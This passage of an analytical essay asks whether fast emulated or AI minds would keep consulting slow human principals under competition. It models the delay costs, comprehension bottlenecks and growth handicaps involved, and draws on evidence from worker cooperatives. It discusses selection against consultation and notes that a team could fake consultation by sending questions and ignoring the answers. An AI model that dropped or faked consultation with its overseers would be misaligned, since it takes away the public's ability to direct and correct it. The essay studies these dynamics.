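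Alexander is much more pessimistic. In his 2014 post, he was "pretty sure" that fierce competition and the ability to edit minds must strip away everything that isn't maximally productive, including love and hobbies. In his review, he suggests that employers could give emulations a simulated stimulant that acts only on the useful parts of the brain, and restore a backup if anything went wrong. They could also take control of workers' reward centres so that they never wanted to think about anything except the task. He sees little difference between an economy of such workers and one in which automated companies make goods only for one another.

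In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander had underrated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, he argued, and workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to sustain. He pointed out that Alexander himself, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding medical job, was the sort of worker employers in an emulation economy would want to copy unaltered. Hanson offered no assurances about the long term.

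Hanson also counted breaks as part of being productive. He estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent per minute of rest, so a person needs to rest for about a tenth of the working day. But this doesn't apply to spurs, which stop before they tire.

Curiosity and friendship are harder to replace, because their benefits often come long after the time spent on them. A worker on a project lasting years would probably need both, at least until someone found an edit that made them unnecessary. One such edit could be enough, because, as a commenter below Hanson's reply observed, a slight improvement to a single emulation could let its copies take over a whole industry.

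### When competition produces affection and play

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that competition created many of the values it supposedly threatens. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk about a world of many competing AIs, he notes that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single perfect species has replaced the rest. When a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which keeps many types alive. He explains human values similarly. Affection helps individuals form alliances, play and curiosity help them explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats.

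If Millidge is right, play has survived partly because it helps animals learn, and Bostrom's doubts about costly display don't apply to that explanation. But Millidge's argument depends on several conditions. The parties must have roughly equal power, which makes coalitions worthwhile. They must be able to gain from cooperating, communicate well, and remember who cheated them. Cheating must be possible, since many of our values exist to restrain it. Minds must also be too limited to calculate the best move every time, so that they rely on rules such as "don't steal". A mind that could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit it might cooperate for centuries without having anything we would recognise as a value.

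Emulations meet some of these conditions, since they would start with human limits on calculation and their clans would have reputations to protect. But a copy that exists for an hour has no future dealings of its own, so its good behaviour depends on its clan. Easy inspection might also make cheating so rare that the values that guard against it would fade, although Millidge thinks that might be a good thing.

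### Selection for patience

Competition might also favour minds that care about the distant future, whatever else they value. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2013 that "what natural selection selects for is patience." People who care what happens in a thousand years have a reason to save and to shape their successors that people who care only about themselves in the near term lack. A patient mind that loves art can work as hard as its rivals today and leave the art for later. Its daily life might look like drudgery, but it would still love art and plan to use its earnings for it.

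Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replied that fanatics can be patient too. He uses the replicator equation, a standard model of how the shares of a population change:

dx/dt = x(f − F)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads and F is the population's average rate. A group's share grows whenever f is greater than F. In one example, well-meaning people who care about the long term start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. A fanatical group starts at 0.2 percent and spreads at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The well-meaning group rises to just over 20 percent, then declines once the fanatics' growth has raised the average above 1.5.

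Crawford doesn't think any fanatical group would keep such an advantage forever. He doubts that anyone can predict these rates, and the example mainly shows that patience alone doesn't determine whose values win. He also thinks careful altruists hesitate more than fanatics before taking drastic action, because they know they may be wrong about the consequences or their own values.

### Loyalty to people outside the clan

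Becoming a joyless worker and ceasing to serve humanity are separate changes. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes labour, the values that direct it and what those values protect. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, but the parents' love directs it. Similarly, the workers in Bostrom's all-work scenario could serve ordinary humans faithfully, and charming, sociable emulations could ignore those humans.

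Shulman's argument predicts that members of a clan will be strongly loyal to one another, but not what aims they will share. If the founder was devoted to answering to the public, resetting the copies would preserve that devotion. But the clan's advantages come from its members' willingness to die for one another's projects, and loyalty to outsiders doesn't add to those advantages unless the outsiders pay for it. Choosing saved states by output could even weaken loyalty to outsiders, since people may well work fastest when they aren't wondering what anyone else would think. With Hanson's contracts, copies need no special loyalty to the clan or the public, and outsiders can expect whatever the contract promises them and a court will enforce.

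In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, a rented executive module would make decisions using a model of its client's goals, which is quicker than asking the client. Bostrom's distinction between extinction and a shrinking share also applies to teams that kept consulting the public. They could survive indefinitely and still have almost no influence on what happened.

The values Millidge describes would offer humans little protection, because they develop among parties of roughly equal power who deal with one another repeatedly. Fast clans would deal with each other on those terms much more often than with people who take 1,000 subjective days to reply. Patience can serve anyone's interests, but the hesitation Crawford attributes to careful altruists resembles what makes a team stop and ask. Carlsmith lists less reflective agents among those that might have a competitive edge, and suggests that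 having to protect frail biological humans could be a weakness that rivals don't share.

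## What does it cost a fast mind to consult slow humans?

A team loses little thinking time by stopping to ask a human if it thinks at human speed, and a great deal if it thinks a thousand times faster. A simple formula illustrates why, though it is not a result from the literature.

Suppose a project needs W days of subjective work from a team with speed factor s. The team consults its principals, the people it answers to, n times. Each consultation has a latency of h, meaning that h calendar days pass between the question and the answer. If the project stands still during each wait, it takes

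T = W/s + nh

calendar days. The table applies the formula to a project that needs ten years of work (3,650 days) and ten consultations of one day each.

| Speed factor | Days without asking | Days with ten questions | Times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,650 | 3,660 | 1.003 |
| 10 | 365 | 375 | 1.027 |
| 100 | 36.5 | 46.5 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.65 | 13.65 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 10.004 | 2,700 |

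Waiting for humans to answer questions adds ten days to the project, whatever the team's speed. A team running at ten times human speed would hardly notice the delay, but one running at 1,000 times human speed would spend almost three quarters of the project waiting.

No speed can bring the total below nh, which is ten days here. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on parallel processors. The forum post *AI's most important number has never been measured* explains that if a fraction f of a job can't be sped up, speeding up the rest can't make the whole job more than 1/f times faster. If a quarter of the job is fixed, the limit is four times faster. In the example, ten of the 3,660 days at human speed are fixed, so the limit is 366 times. A team with a speed factor of 1,000 gets a 268-fold gain. Running at a million times human speed would take 1,000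 times as much hardware and finish the project less than four days sooner.

Assuming an answer within one day is also optimistic. Forethought notes that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, a rule that may have delayed the first COVID vaccines. Fifteen days is 41 subjective years at a speed factor of 1,000, and ten consultations of that length would make the project 42 times as long. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes research today, in which legal agreements and data approvals take many months and revisions after peer review can take years.

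### How many questions would a project need?

The example fixes the number of questions at ten, but longer projects may need more. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models people directing AI agents and concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, because some share of the decisions are new enough that the agent can't predict what the person wants. Errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of an error-free run between checks at 80 percent or higher, a person has to check every 22 steps. With 99.9 percent reliability, the person can wait 223 steps, but a project twice as long still needs twice as many checks.

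If a fast team likewise asks one question per subjective year, waiting for answers slows longer projects by the same factor. At a speed factor of 1,000, a project of 100 subjective years takes 136.5 days instead of 36.5, which is again 3.7 times as long.

Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is largely built into the model's assumptions and lists ways it could fail. One general answer might settle many smaller decisions, and a computer might check a proof that a person would otherwise have to inspect. An agent might also learn to predict later answers from earlier ones. If the share of decisions it couldn't predict fell in inverse proportion to the time it had worked, the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of the project's length.

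A team running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a year in less than nine hours of calendar time. This gives it an advantage, because the public will hardly have changed its mind since its last answer. The greater danger is that the team's own understanding of the public's answer has changed.

### Four costs of waiting

A fast team that objects to consulting slow humans might have any of four problems in mind, and delay is only one of them. If the team stays awake during a one-day wait at a speed factor of 1,000, its members live through 1,000 subjective days. Their hardware does no useful work, and the project finishes a calendar day later. If the members pause or slow down instead, they lose touch with fast colleagues on other teams, who live through those 1,000 days without them.

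| What the team does | Subjective wait | Hardware | Project delay | Fast colleagues' time missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays awake | 1,000 days | In use, no output | 1 day | None |
| Pauses | None | Free for others | 1 day | 1,000 days |
| Slows to human speed | 1 day | 99.9 percent free | 1 day | 999 days |
| Works on something else | None | Productive | 1 day | None |

Staying awake during the waits is the most expensive option. If hardware and energy for a subjective year cost $1,000, the ten years of work cost $10,000 per member, but ten one-day waits add 27.4 subjective years and $27,400. Pausing avoids most of the added cost if another mind can rent the hardware. If nobody does, the team still pays the rent, and pausing would save only about half, since Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling.

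Slowing down saves almost as much as pausing, but *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Hanson's blog, notes that a mind that changes speed for long may have to move to different hardware, which could be costly.

The team can preserve its total output by working on other projects while it waits for answers. Suppose it rotates among four projects like the one in the example, spending a subjective year on each before asking a question and moving on. By the time it returns to a project, the answer has arrived. The team finishes all four in about two weeks, roughly as long as a rival that never consults would take to do them one after another. But the rival finishes its first project on the fourth day, while the team finishes nothing until the second week.

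This schedule works only if the members have enough other work that doesn't depend on the missing answers, and they have to pick up each project after three years away. Emulations could avoid forgetting by pausing the copies that asked the question and running other copies on their hardware. The paused copies would resume with the problem fresh in their minds, but would have missed what everyone else did in the meantime.

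A team can also ask all ten questions at once, so that it waits one day instead of ten and finishes in 4.65 days. This works only if no question depends on the answer to another. A team could ask in advance about every possible outcome, but for a chain of ten yes-or-no questions it would have to ask 1,023. The delay therefore depends on the longest chain of dependent questions, which a team that plans well may be able to keep short.

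Pausing, slowing down and switching projects change what the team experiences and what it pays, but none of them makes the answer arrive sooner.

### Does waiting require a taste for isolation?

A team that stays awake while it waits for human answers needs people who can tolerate long silences. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. It has time to read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap while a friend's dropped teacup falls to the carpet. Even at 1,000 times human speed, a five-second spoken sentence lasts 83 subjective minutes. Someone who stayed awake for the answer to every question in the example would wait more than a quarter of a century in total.

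A mind doesn't experience a delay while it is paused. The forum post *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* argues that very fast minds would split into separate cultures because messages would seem to take so long. Several commenters replied that a fast mind could just wait, and one said they would go to sleep for a few milliseconds if they got bored watching a bullet cross the room.

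So consultation doesn't in itself favour people who tolerate isolation. A sociable person who would hate to spend years without news could work on a team that paused. She would have to accept that her friends on other teams would be 27 years older by the end of the project, but her closest colleagues would still be with her if the whole team paused together.

Pausing would also limit value drift. Members who paused would live through one subjective year between answers, while those who stayed awake would live through about 3.7.

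### Explaining a year of work in a day

A quick answer from humans is of little use if they don't understand the question. Suppose a team of 20 fast minds writes down some of what it learns, at 1,000 words per member per working day. After a subjective year of 250 working days, it has five million words. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, analysed 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, someone who read for eight hours without a break would finish about 114,000 words, just over 2 percent of the total, and have no time left to think. The team would have to choose which 2 percent to show, and its choice could determine the answer.

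Talking wouldn't help much. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech carries information at a similar rate across 17 languages, about 39 bits per second, because languages spoken faster pack less information into each syllable. At a speed factor of 1,000, two team members could tell each other as much in 29 seconds of calendar time as they could tell a human in eight hours. The paper also cites an estimate that all human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. Critics object that this leaves out the unconscious control of movement, but the limit does seem to apply to deliberate tasks such as reading a briefing and deciding how to respond.

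The human's background knowledge matters too. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a specialist may quickly recognise a familiar limitation, while someone from another field needs substantial preparation to reach the same judgement. After a few subjective years, a fast team may be so far ahead that even human specialists in its field would need such preparation.

Consultation can become a formality when the humans don't understand what they are approving, as can already happen with people who supervise AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. It proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, as examiners do in a thesis defence, and stop the work if those people can't explain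 it without help from AI.

If the public or its representatives had to meet a similar standard, the delay would grow with the amount of work they had to understand. Suppose they need one day to understand each subjective year of work. Ten years of work then takes them ten days, however the team groups its questions, so approved work can't advance faster than 365 times human speed. If they need a week for each year, the limit is 52 times. The team couldn't raise these limits by thinking faster, but it might by explaining its work more clearly.

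More readers would help up to a point. Forty-four people could read the five million words in a day if each took a different part, but they would then have to explain their parts to one another. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, says that adding people works best when a task divides into parts, and that companies and governments often respond more slowly than their members do.

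The team could press people to answer sooner, but the answers might get worse. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to people being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At a thousandfold acceleration, they would be awake for one minute a day. Forethought also imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis compressed to 31 hours, with President Kennedy having 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

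### Conversation across speeds and distances

Written questions and answers are a poor substitute for a conversation, in which people can interrupt and ask what a word means. But a conversation requires both sides to run at similar speeds. *Fast Em Bosses* suggests that a slow emulation could move to faster hardware for a meeting, but a biological human can't, so the fast mind has to slow down. During an hour's talk at human speed, its colleagues running 1,000 times faster would live through almost 42 days. The post predicts that emulations who often talk to humans will run at near-human speed. A fast team could keep one member at that speed to deal with the public, but she would live through one day for every 1,000 of theirs and would soon know the public better than she knew her team.

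Distance also slows conversations between fast minds. At a speed factor of 1,000, light travels 300 kilometres per subjective second. Hanson limits natural meetings to minds within 15 kilometres of each other because a signal can cover that distance and return in a tenth of a subjective second, about as long as a human reaction. *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* puts typical delays across the world at 200 to 300 milliseconds, which would feel like three to five minutes. Teams on different continents would have to exchange messages instead of talking.

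Five minutes is trivial beside the 1,000 days spent waiting for a human. At a million times human speed, however, the same signal takes two to three and a half subjective days, so even equally fast allies on other continents would seem slow to answer.

### When delay matters less

Hanson doesn't think that running faster than humans would by itself add much to economic growth. Since a subjective year costs about the same at any speed, 1,000 minds running at human speed can do as much work per day as one mind running 1,000 times faster, for about the same money. If the 1,000 minds can divide a project among themselves, they finish it just as soon. Consulting the public still adds ten days, but none of them experiences more than ten days of waiting.

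Many projects also have to wait for things other than answers. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the O-ring theory, an economic model in which the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a complicated process limits its speed. Liang gives the example of an agent that designs a perfect drug in seconds and then needs years of clinical trials. If a team asks its question when a trial starts and doesn't need the answer until the trial ends, the consultation causes no delay. If the team must instead wait ten days for an answer before starting to build a factory, and construction takes 200 days, the wait adds only 5 percent to the total time.

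Delay matters most when thinking is the slowest part of the work and a rival is trying to finish first. *Fast Em Bosses* predicts that people would want faster minds when projects race each other or last for a substantial part of the economy's doubling time. Mathematicians and programmers might have little to wait for except other people's answers. In the example, a rival that ran at 1,000 times human speed and consulted nobody would finish before the consulting team heard back about its third question.

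## How quickly would competition eliminate those who pay that cost?

How soon teams that consult would become rare depends on how much more slowly they grow than rivals that never consult, and on how long the competition lasts. Such a rival may finish a project first, but we can't predict the timing from that alone.

A practice's growth handicap, written d, is the fraction by which it lowers a group's growth rate relative to its rivals'. Suppose the rivals grow at rate g and a group that consults grows at (1 − d)g. By the time the rivals have doubled n times, the consulting group has doubled (1 − d)n times, so the ratio of its size to theirs has changed by a factor of

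2^((1 − d)n) / 2^n = 2^(−dn)

If a group's growth rate is lower than its rivals' by a fraction d, its size relative to theirs halves every 1/d doublings of the rivals. With a handicap of 5 percent, halving takes 20 doublings. That is 300 years if the economy doubles every 15 years, as it does now, or 20 months if it doubles monthly, as Hanson assumes for emulations. With a handicap of 50 percent, the group's relative size falls about a thousandfold over the same 20 doublings.

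| Handicap | Time to halve, 15-year doublings | Time to halve, monthly doublings | Ratio left after 12 doublings | Ratio left after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,500 years | 8 years | 92% | 85% |
| 5 percent | 300 years | 20 months | 66% | 44% |
| 20 percent | 75 years | 5 months | 19% | 4% |
| 50 percent | 30 years | 2 months | 1.6% | 0.02% |

None of these groups shrinks. Even a group with a 50 percent handicap grows about 4,000-fold in the time its rivals take to double 24 times, but those rivals grow about 17 million-fold.

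If a team's projects take 3.7 times as long because it waits for answers, its growth handicap depends on how much of its growth comes from those projects. The handicap would be 73 percent if all of it did, and about 7 percent if only a tenth did. In an economy that doubles monthly, a single ten-day wait leaves a group about a fifth smaller than it would have been, but it doesn't slow the group's later growth, so the gap widens only if the group waits again.

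### How long would the competition last?

Hanson estimates from the pattern of earlier eras that the emulation era would last a year or two, which is 12 to 24 doublings at one doubling a month. If consulting and non-consulting groups started out equal in size, a 5 percent handicap in growth rate would cut the consulting groups' share from 50 percent to 30 percent after two years, and a 50 percent handicap would cut it to about one part in 4,000.

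The number of doublings is very uncertain. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted a series of growth rates to estimates of world output over two million years. The hunting and farming eras each lasted between 7.5 and 9 doublings. If the emulation era lasted equally long, a group with a 5 percent handicap would keep about three quarters of its initial relative size, and one with a 50 percent handicap would keep 4 to 7 percent. But Hanson also suggests that the next economy might double about every two weeks. Two years would then contain 52 doublings, and even a 5 percent handicap would reduce a group to a sixth of its initial relative size.

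A small handicap is survivable on most of these assumptions, but a large one is ruinous on all of them. However, two past eras are a tiny sample, and AI has progressed so much faster than Hanson expected that an era of emulations might be shorter or never begin. The competition might also continue after that era ended, because whatever came next might begin with the shares of wealth and influence that the emulations left behind.

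This would seem slow to the emulations themselves. A group with a 5 percent handicap takes 20 months to halve in relative size, which is almost 1,700 subjective years at a speed factor of 1,000. Over that much experience, value drift seems more likely than slow growth to end the habit of asking.

### When a small cost is fatal

The formula assumes that a consulting group can pay its way and still grow. At subsistence wages, it may not be able to.

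Suppose hardware and energy for one copy cost $1,000 per subjective year, and rivals who don't consult earn exactly that. A clan of 1,000 copies pools its wages and has no savings. Consulting reduces its output by 5 percent, so each copy earns $950, and the clan can afford only 950 copies the following year. Each remaining copy still earns $950, so the clan keeps shrinking by 5 percent a year and halves in less than 14 subjective years, or about five calendar days at a speed factor of 1,000.

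The result differs so much from 20 months because groups at subsistence bid for existing hardware, and the handicapped group's loss compounds with every subjective year's wages, or 83 times per monthly doubling. In the original calculation, each group grows as the economy builds new hardware, and the handicap takes away a fraction of that growth.

Copies that can't pay for full speed wouldn't have to die, since Hanson expects retirement at a slower speed to be very cheap. But a team of retirees running that slowly would do hardly any research. Shulman expects groups in danger of falling below subsistence to take desperate measures, including altering their minds to be more productive at some risk of insanity or changed values. Giving up consultation would seem a mild sacrifice by comparison.

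### Reserves, saving and niches

Savings of $1,000 per copy would cover the $50 shortfall for 20 subjective years, which is only a week of calendar time. Income from capital is much better protection. If investments grow as fast as an economy that doubles monthly, they return about 0.8 percent per subjective year, so $6,000 of capital per copy would cover the shortfall indefinitely. A copy that lost half its output would need $60,000. Hanson similarly expects retired humans to live off fast-growing investments. But a group that spends all its investment income doesn't grow, so its share of the economy still falls.

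A group that saves more could do better. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys economists' models of which firms and investors survive. In some of them, an investor's share of total wealth depends on both how much they save and how well they invest. Suppose rivals reinvest 90 percent of their income. A consulting group that earns 5 percent less on its capital but reinvests 95 percent of its income will grow slightly faster than its rivals. This works only while the rivals spend some of their income on themselves, and Hanson expects the most successful emulations to spend very little.

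A niche can also protect a slow group if its rivals don't need the same resources. In his 1998 paper, Hanson finds that farming mostly replaced hunting, which makes sense because both needed land and labour. Industry complemented farming, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms. A consulting team might likewise prosper by selling something that faster groups need, such as work the public trusts. It would not have this protection if it competed with them for the same hardware and customers.

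### Owners can select faster than growth does

An owner can compare two kinds of worker in a trial instead of waiting for one to outgrow the other. If output typically varies by about 20 percent from one copy to the next, a trial with 250 copies that consult and 250 that don't would detect a 5 percent difference in average output about four times out of five. Even if the trial took ten calendar days to include enough waiting, the owner could switch entirely to the better performers as soon as it ended, whereas unequal growth would take 20 months just to halve the relative size of the losing group.

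Investors could do the same to whole firms. Blume and Easley point out that if investors understood every firm and could trade claims on every possible outcome, they would never fund a firm that failed to maximise profits. The theory that markets select for profit-maximising firms would then be "trivially, and instantly, correct". If some investors misjudge a firm, it can keep going for as long as they have money to put into it. The same would presumably be true of a firm whose investors understood what consultation costs and chose to pay for it.

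### How strongly do real markets select?

Many unproductive firms survive in real markets, although more productive ones are more likely to. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five to one. Roughly 60 to 80 percent of a producer's productivity advantage or disadvantage carries over to the next year.

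Syverson uses a simple model to explain how such gaps can last. Each firm pays a fixed cost and hires workers until another one would add nothing to its profit. More productive firms hire more people, but none takes over the whole market, because a firm's costs eventually rise as it grows or some customers prefer a different product. Only firms below a certain level of productivity can't cover their fixed costs and have to close.

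A consulting team in such a market would only have to stay above the cutoff. Good firms today stop growing partly because they can't duplicate their best managers, so copying would probably raise that cutoff. Hanson expects an emulation economy to eliminate unproductive practices faster than ours does.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive by making positive profits, whatever their motives, and need only do better than their actual competitors. So if every fast team consulted the public, none would lose ground to the others by doing so.

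Alchian also warned against reading too much into long survival. He borrowed an example in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A few consulting teams that lasted for years might likewise have been lucky.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested whether more productive firms grow faster. They studied 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, productivity accounted for 14 percent of the variation in sales growth in Britain, the lowest of the four countries, and 19 percent in France, the highest. Almost all of this came from changes in firms' productivity over time. Firms that were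 steadily more productive than their competitors grew hardly any faster. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States than in France and Germany, though it was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

The link between firms' productivity and growth is similarly loose in Canadian tax records. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that growth in firms' fixed assets first rises with labour productivity and then falls, so the most productive firms don't expand fastest.

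One reason for these results may be that markets reward profit, which depends on demand as well as efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so measures based on revenue understate their efficiency. Earlier studies that used these measures had therefore confused the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and underestimated both. Selection on efficiency looks stronger than those studies suggested, but because demand also matters, customers who value consultation could keep a less efficient team in business.

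In some of the models Blume and Easley describe, prices change as capital moves between firms, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

This suggests that a practice that reduces output by 5 percent may reduce growth by much less than 5 percent. But it doesn't show that the practice would survive 20 doublings of the world economy. The years that Dosi and colleagues studied cover only about half a doubling. Over that period, the formula predicts that a 5 percent growth handicap would reduce a group's relative size by less than 2 percent, which would be too small to detect among firms' ordinary fluctuations.

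### Could the majority wait until rivals reach 1 percent?

If selection is slow, a majority that wants to preserve consultation might not need to stop every defector immediately. Peter McCluskey, who doubted that slow humans could supervise emulations closely, has suggested a similar approach to altered emulations that lack something people value, such as consciousness or fun. A society might tolerate them until they reached about 1 percent of the population and then suppress them. He noted that most laws are meant to keep crime at a tolerable level, and that punishing drunk drivers works better than banning alcohol.

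McCluskey thought the policy would work only if the variants' advantage was small. He expected alterations to existing emulations to bring modest gains, which would leave the fastest emulations plenty of time to react. If uploading itself removed the valuable trait, he expected the advantage to be so large that enforcement would have to be draconian and start early.

The growth formula supports him. To go from 1 percent of the population to half, a group has to grow 99-fold relative to everyone else, which is about 6.6 relative doublings. If everyone else grows 5 percent more slowly, this takes the group 133 doublings, or 11 years if it doubles every month. If they grow 50 percent more slowly, it takes 13 doublings, or 13 months. In today's economy, the first change would take about 2,000 years and the second about 200.

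A long warning period would also precede the threshold. A variant that starts as one mind in a million takes twice as long to reach 1 percent of the population as it then takes to grow from 1 percent to half.

At subsistence wages, the policy is much more dangerous. If nobody has savings and everyone spends their wages on hardware, a 5 percent loss of output lets the minority who don't consult grow from 1 percent to half in about 90 subjective years, or 33 days at a speed factor of 1,000. Fast emulations could notice and respond in time, but if they needed public permission first, one round of public hearings might take half the month.

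The majority would also have to measure the minority accurately. McCluskey wrote that an authority enforcing such rules would need to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough not to be fooled. Consultation may be especially easy to fake, because a team can send the public its questions on schedule and continue without reading the answers.

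## Do consultative and democratic organisations survive competition today?

The growth formula only matters if consulting lowers growth. Worker cooperatives, companies with employees on their boards and democratic countries all compete with rivals that consult fewer people before acting. Economists who have compared their results find a much smaller handicap than the theory of collective decisions suggests.

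### What a collective decision costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described two costs that depend on how many people have to agree to a decision. If only a few have to agree, they may choose something that harms everyone else. If many have to agree, bargaining takes longer, and it becomes very slow near unanimity because each person can hold out for a better deal. Let k be the number who must agree, E(k) the expected harm to people whose agreement nobody needs, and D(k) the cost of reaching a decision. The best rule is the k that minimises

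E(k) + D(k)

As k rises, E falls and D rises. For a team running at 1,000 times human speed, D jumps as soon as k includes ordinary humans. By this reasoning, the team should still consult them about decisions that could do great harm, but not about much else.

A team always suffers from its own delays, however, while the harm it does to outsiders affects it only if somebody penalises it. A rival could therefore gain by cutting its own delays, even when the added harm to outsiders outweighs the benefit of deciding faster.

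The law professor Henry Hansmann argued that investors own most firms because they can make collective decisions more easily than workers can. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín 2013) summarises his reasoning that investors agree they want profit, whereas workers may disagree about effort, pay, job security and investment. Copies from one clan would presumably disagree less than ordinary colleagues do, and far less than the public would, so they could vote among themselves fairly easily.

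Voting on pay can also weaken the incentive to work hard. *Why are Worker Cooperatives So Rare?* models a cooperative whose members learn how able they are and then vote on how pay should depend on output. Suppose three members produce goods worth $60, $80 and $160. Equal pay would give each of them $100, so the first two vote for it, and then all three have less reason to work hard. A clan of near-identical copies would mostly avoid this problem because its members would have similar abilities.

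The case for consulting workers rests on what they know and how they respond to being asked. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews arguments that workers with a say share more information and invest more in skills that only their current employer can use, because they can hold the employer to its promises. In a slump, they may also accept a pay cut more readily if their representatives can check that the firm needs it. A firm that asks more people also has a better chance of hearing about a serious mistake in time.

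### Do worker cooperatives fail more often?

The employees of a worker cooperative own it and choose who runs it, usually with one vote each. If voting were a serious burden, cooperatives would probably close sooner than other firms.

Burdín followed 29,125 Uruguayan firms that opened between 1997 and 2009, including 223 cooperatives in which nearly all the workers were members. By the end of the period, 53 percent of the conventional firms had closed, compared with 40 percent of the cooperatives. Burdín also compared firms that started with at least six workers, adjusting for differences in size, starting wages, industry, founding year and payroll tax. In this comparison, a cooperative still open at a given age was 29 percent less likely to close soon afterwards than a conventional firm of the same age. The advantage came from services, and Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing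 or transport.

In Uruguay, cooperatives' survival advantage over conventional firms was slightly wider in the boom of 2004 to 2007 than in the deep recession of 1999 to 2002. This suggests that the advantage doesn't come from members keeping failing cooperatives open to save their jobs, which should have widened the gap most in the recession, when other jobs were scarce. Burdín attributes about a third of the advantage to steadier employment, since cooperatives hire and lay off fewer people as demand changes. A research team wouldn't get that benefit from consulting the public.

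In France, worker cooperatives close about as often as other firms in the long run. *Early Cooperative Survival* (Pérotin 2004) tracked 2,740 cooperatives founded between 1977 and 1993. Of these, 1,660 closed during the period, but most new firms close. A later review, *What do we really know about worker co-operatives?* (Pérotin), puts the closure rate between 1979 and 1998 at 11 percent a year both for cooperatives and for all French firms with employees.

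In *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, Olsen (2013) surveys studies from several countries and concludes that cooperatives survive at least as long as conventional firms. Olsen reports that Americans have founded roughly 2,000 worker cooperatives since the late eighteenth century, and that a 2009 census found 223 still operating. That small number doesn't show that cooperatives are unusually likely to fail, because only 24 percent of new American workplaces of any kind last 18 years.

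More recent work casts doubt on the stronger claim that worker cooperatives survive longer than conventional firms. Mirabel (2025), in *Entry resources and the survival of worker‐owned firms*, matched cooperatives in six cohorts of French firms with conventional firms that had similar starting capital, size and founders. Most of the cooperatives' survival advantage then disappeared. It remained significant in sectors that, unlike advanced research, need little capital and little specialised knowledge.

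Even matched firms may differ in ways that the data don't record, because people choose to form cooperatives. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) comes closer to an experiment by studying Italian firms whose employees bought them and turned them into cooperatives. It compares them with similar firms that restructured in the same year but stayed under conventional owners. After a buyout, firms were 30.5 percent more likely to have no layer of managers. Base pay fell by 9 percent, but profit shares made up the difference.

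Benveniste finds no evidence that this reorganisation hurt productivity. Value added per worker rose by 14 percent relative to the comparison firms, while assets per worker fell by 21 percent, but neither change is statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall in investment, which would matter more than current productivity in a long-term competition for growth.

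### Why cooperatives are rare

Cooperatives make up a tiny share of firms in most countries. *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me* (Dow 2025) reviews four decades of work on cooperatives and concludes that they perform well once they exist but people rarely create them.

A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose people found B cooperatives a year and a fraction c of existing ones close each year. Their number stops changing when closures equal foundings, at

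N = B/c

If cooperatives are 29 percent less likely to close than other firms, they end up 1.4 times as numerous as they would be if they closed at the same rate. But if only five of every 1,000 new firms are cooperatives, they will still be rare, with about seven for every 1,000 conventional firms.

Dow finds good support for two explanations of the low founding rate. Most workers have too little wealth to buy a firm, and those with savings don't want to risk them in the firm that employs them. Lenders are also wary, because they can't easily stop borrowers from taking risks with their money. *Do sunk costs nip worker-owned firms in the bud?* (Mirabel, 2025) offers some support from French manufacturing, where new cooperatives are most likely in sectors that require large unrecoverable investments in skills but hardly any in equipment. *Scale, Scope and Survival* (Monteiro and Stewart, 2012)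 found that cooperatives in Portugal both open and close at lower rates than capitalist firms.

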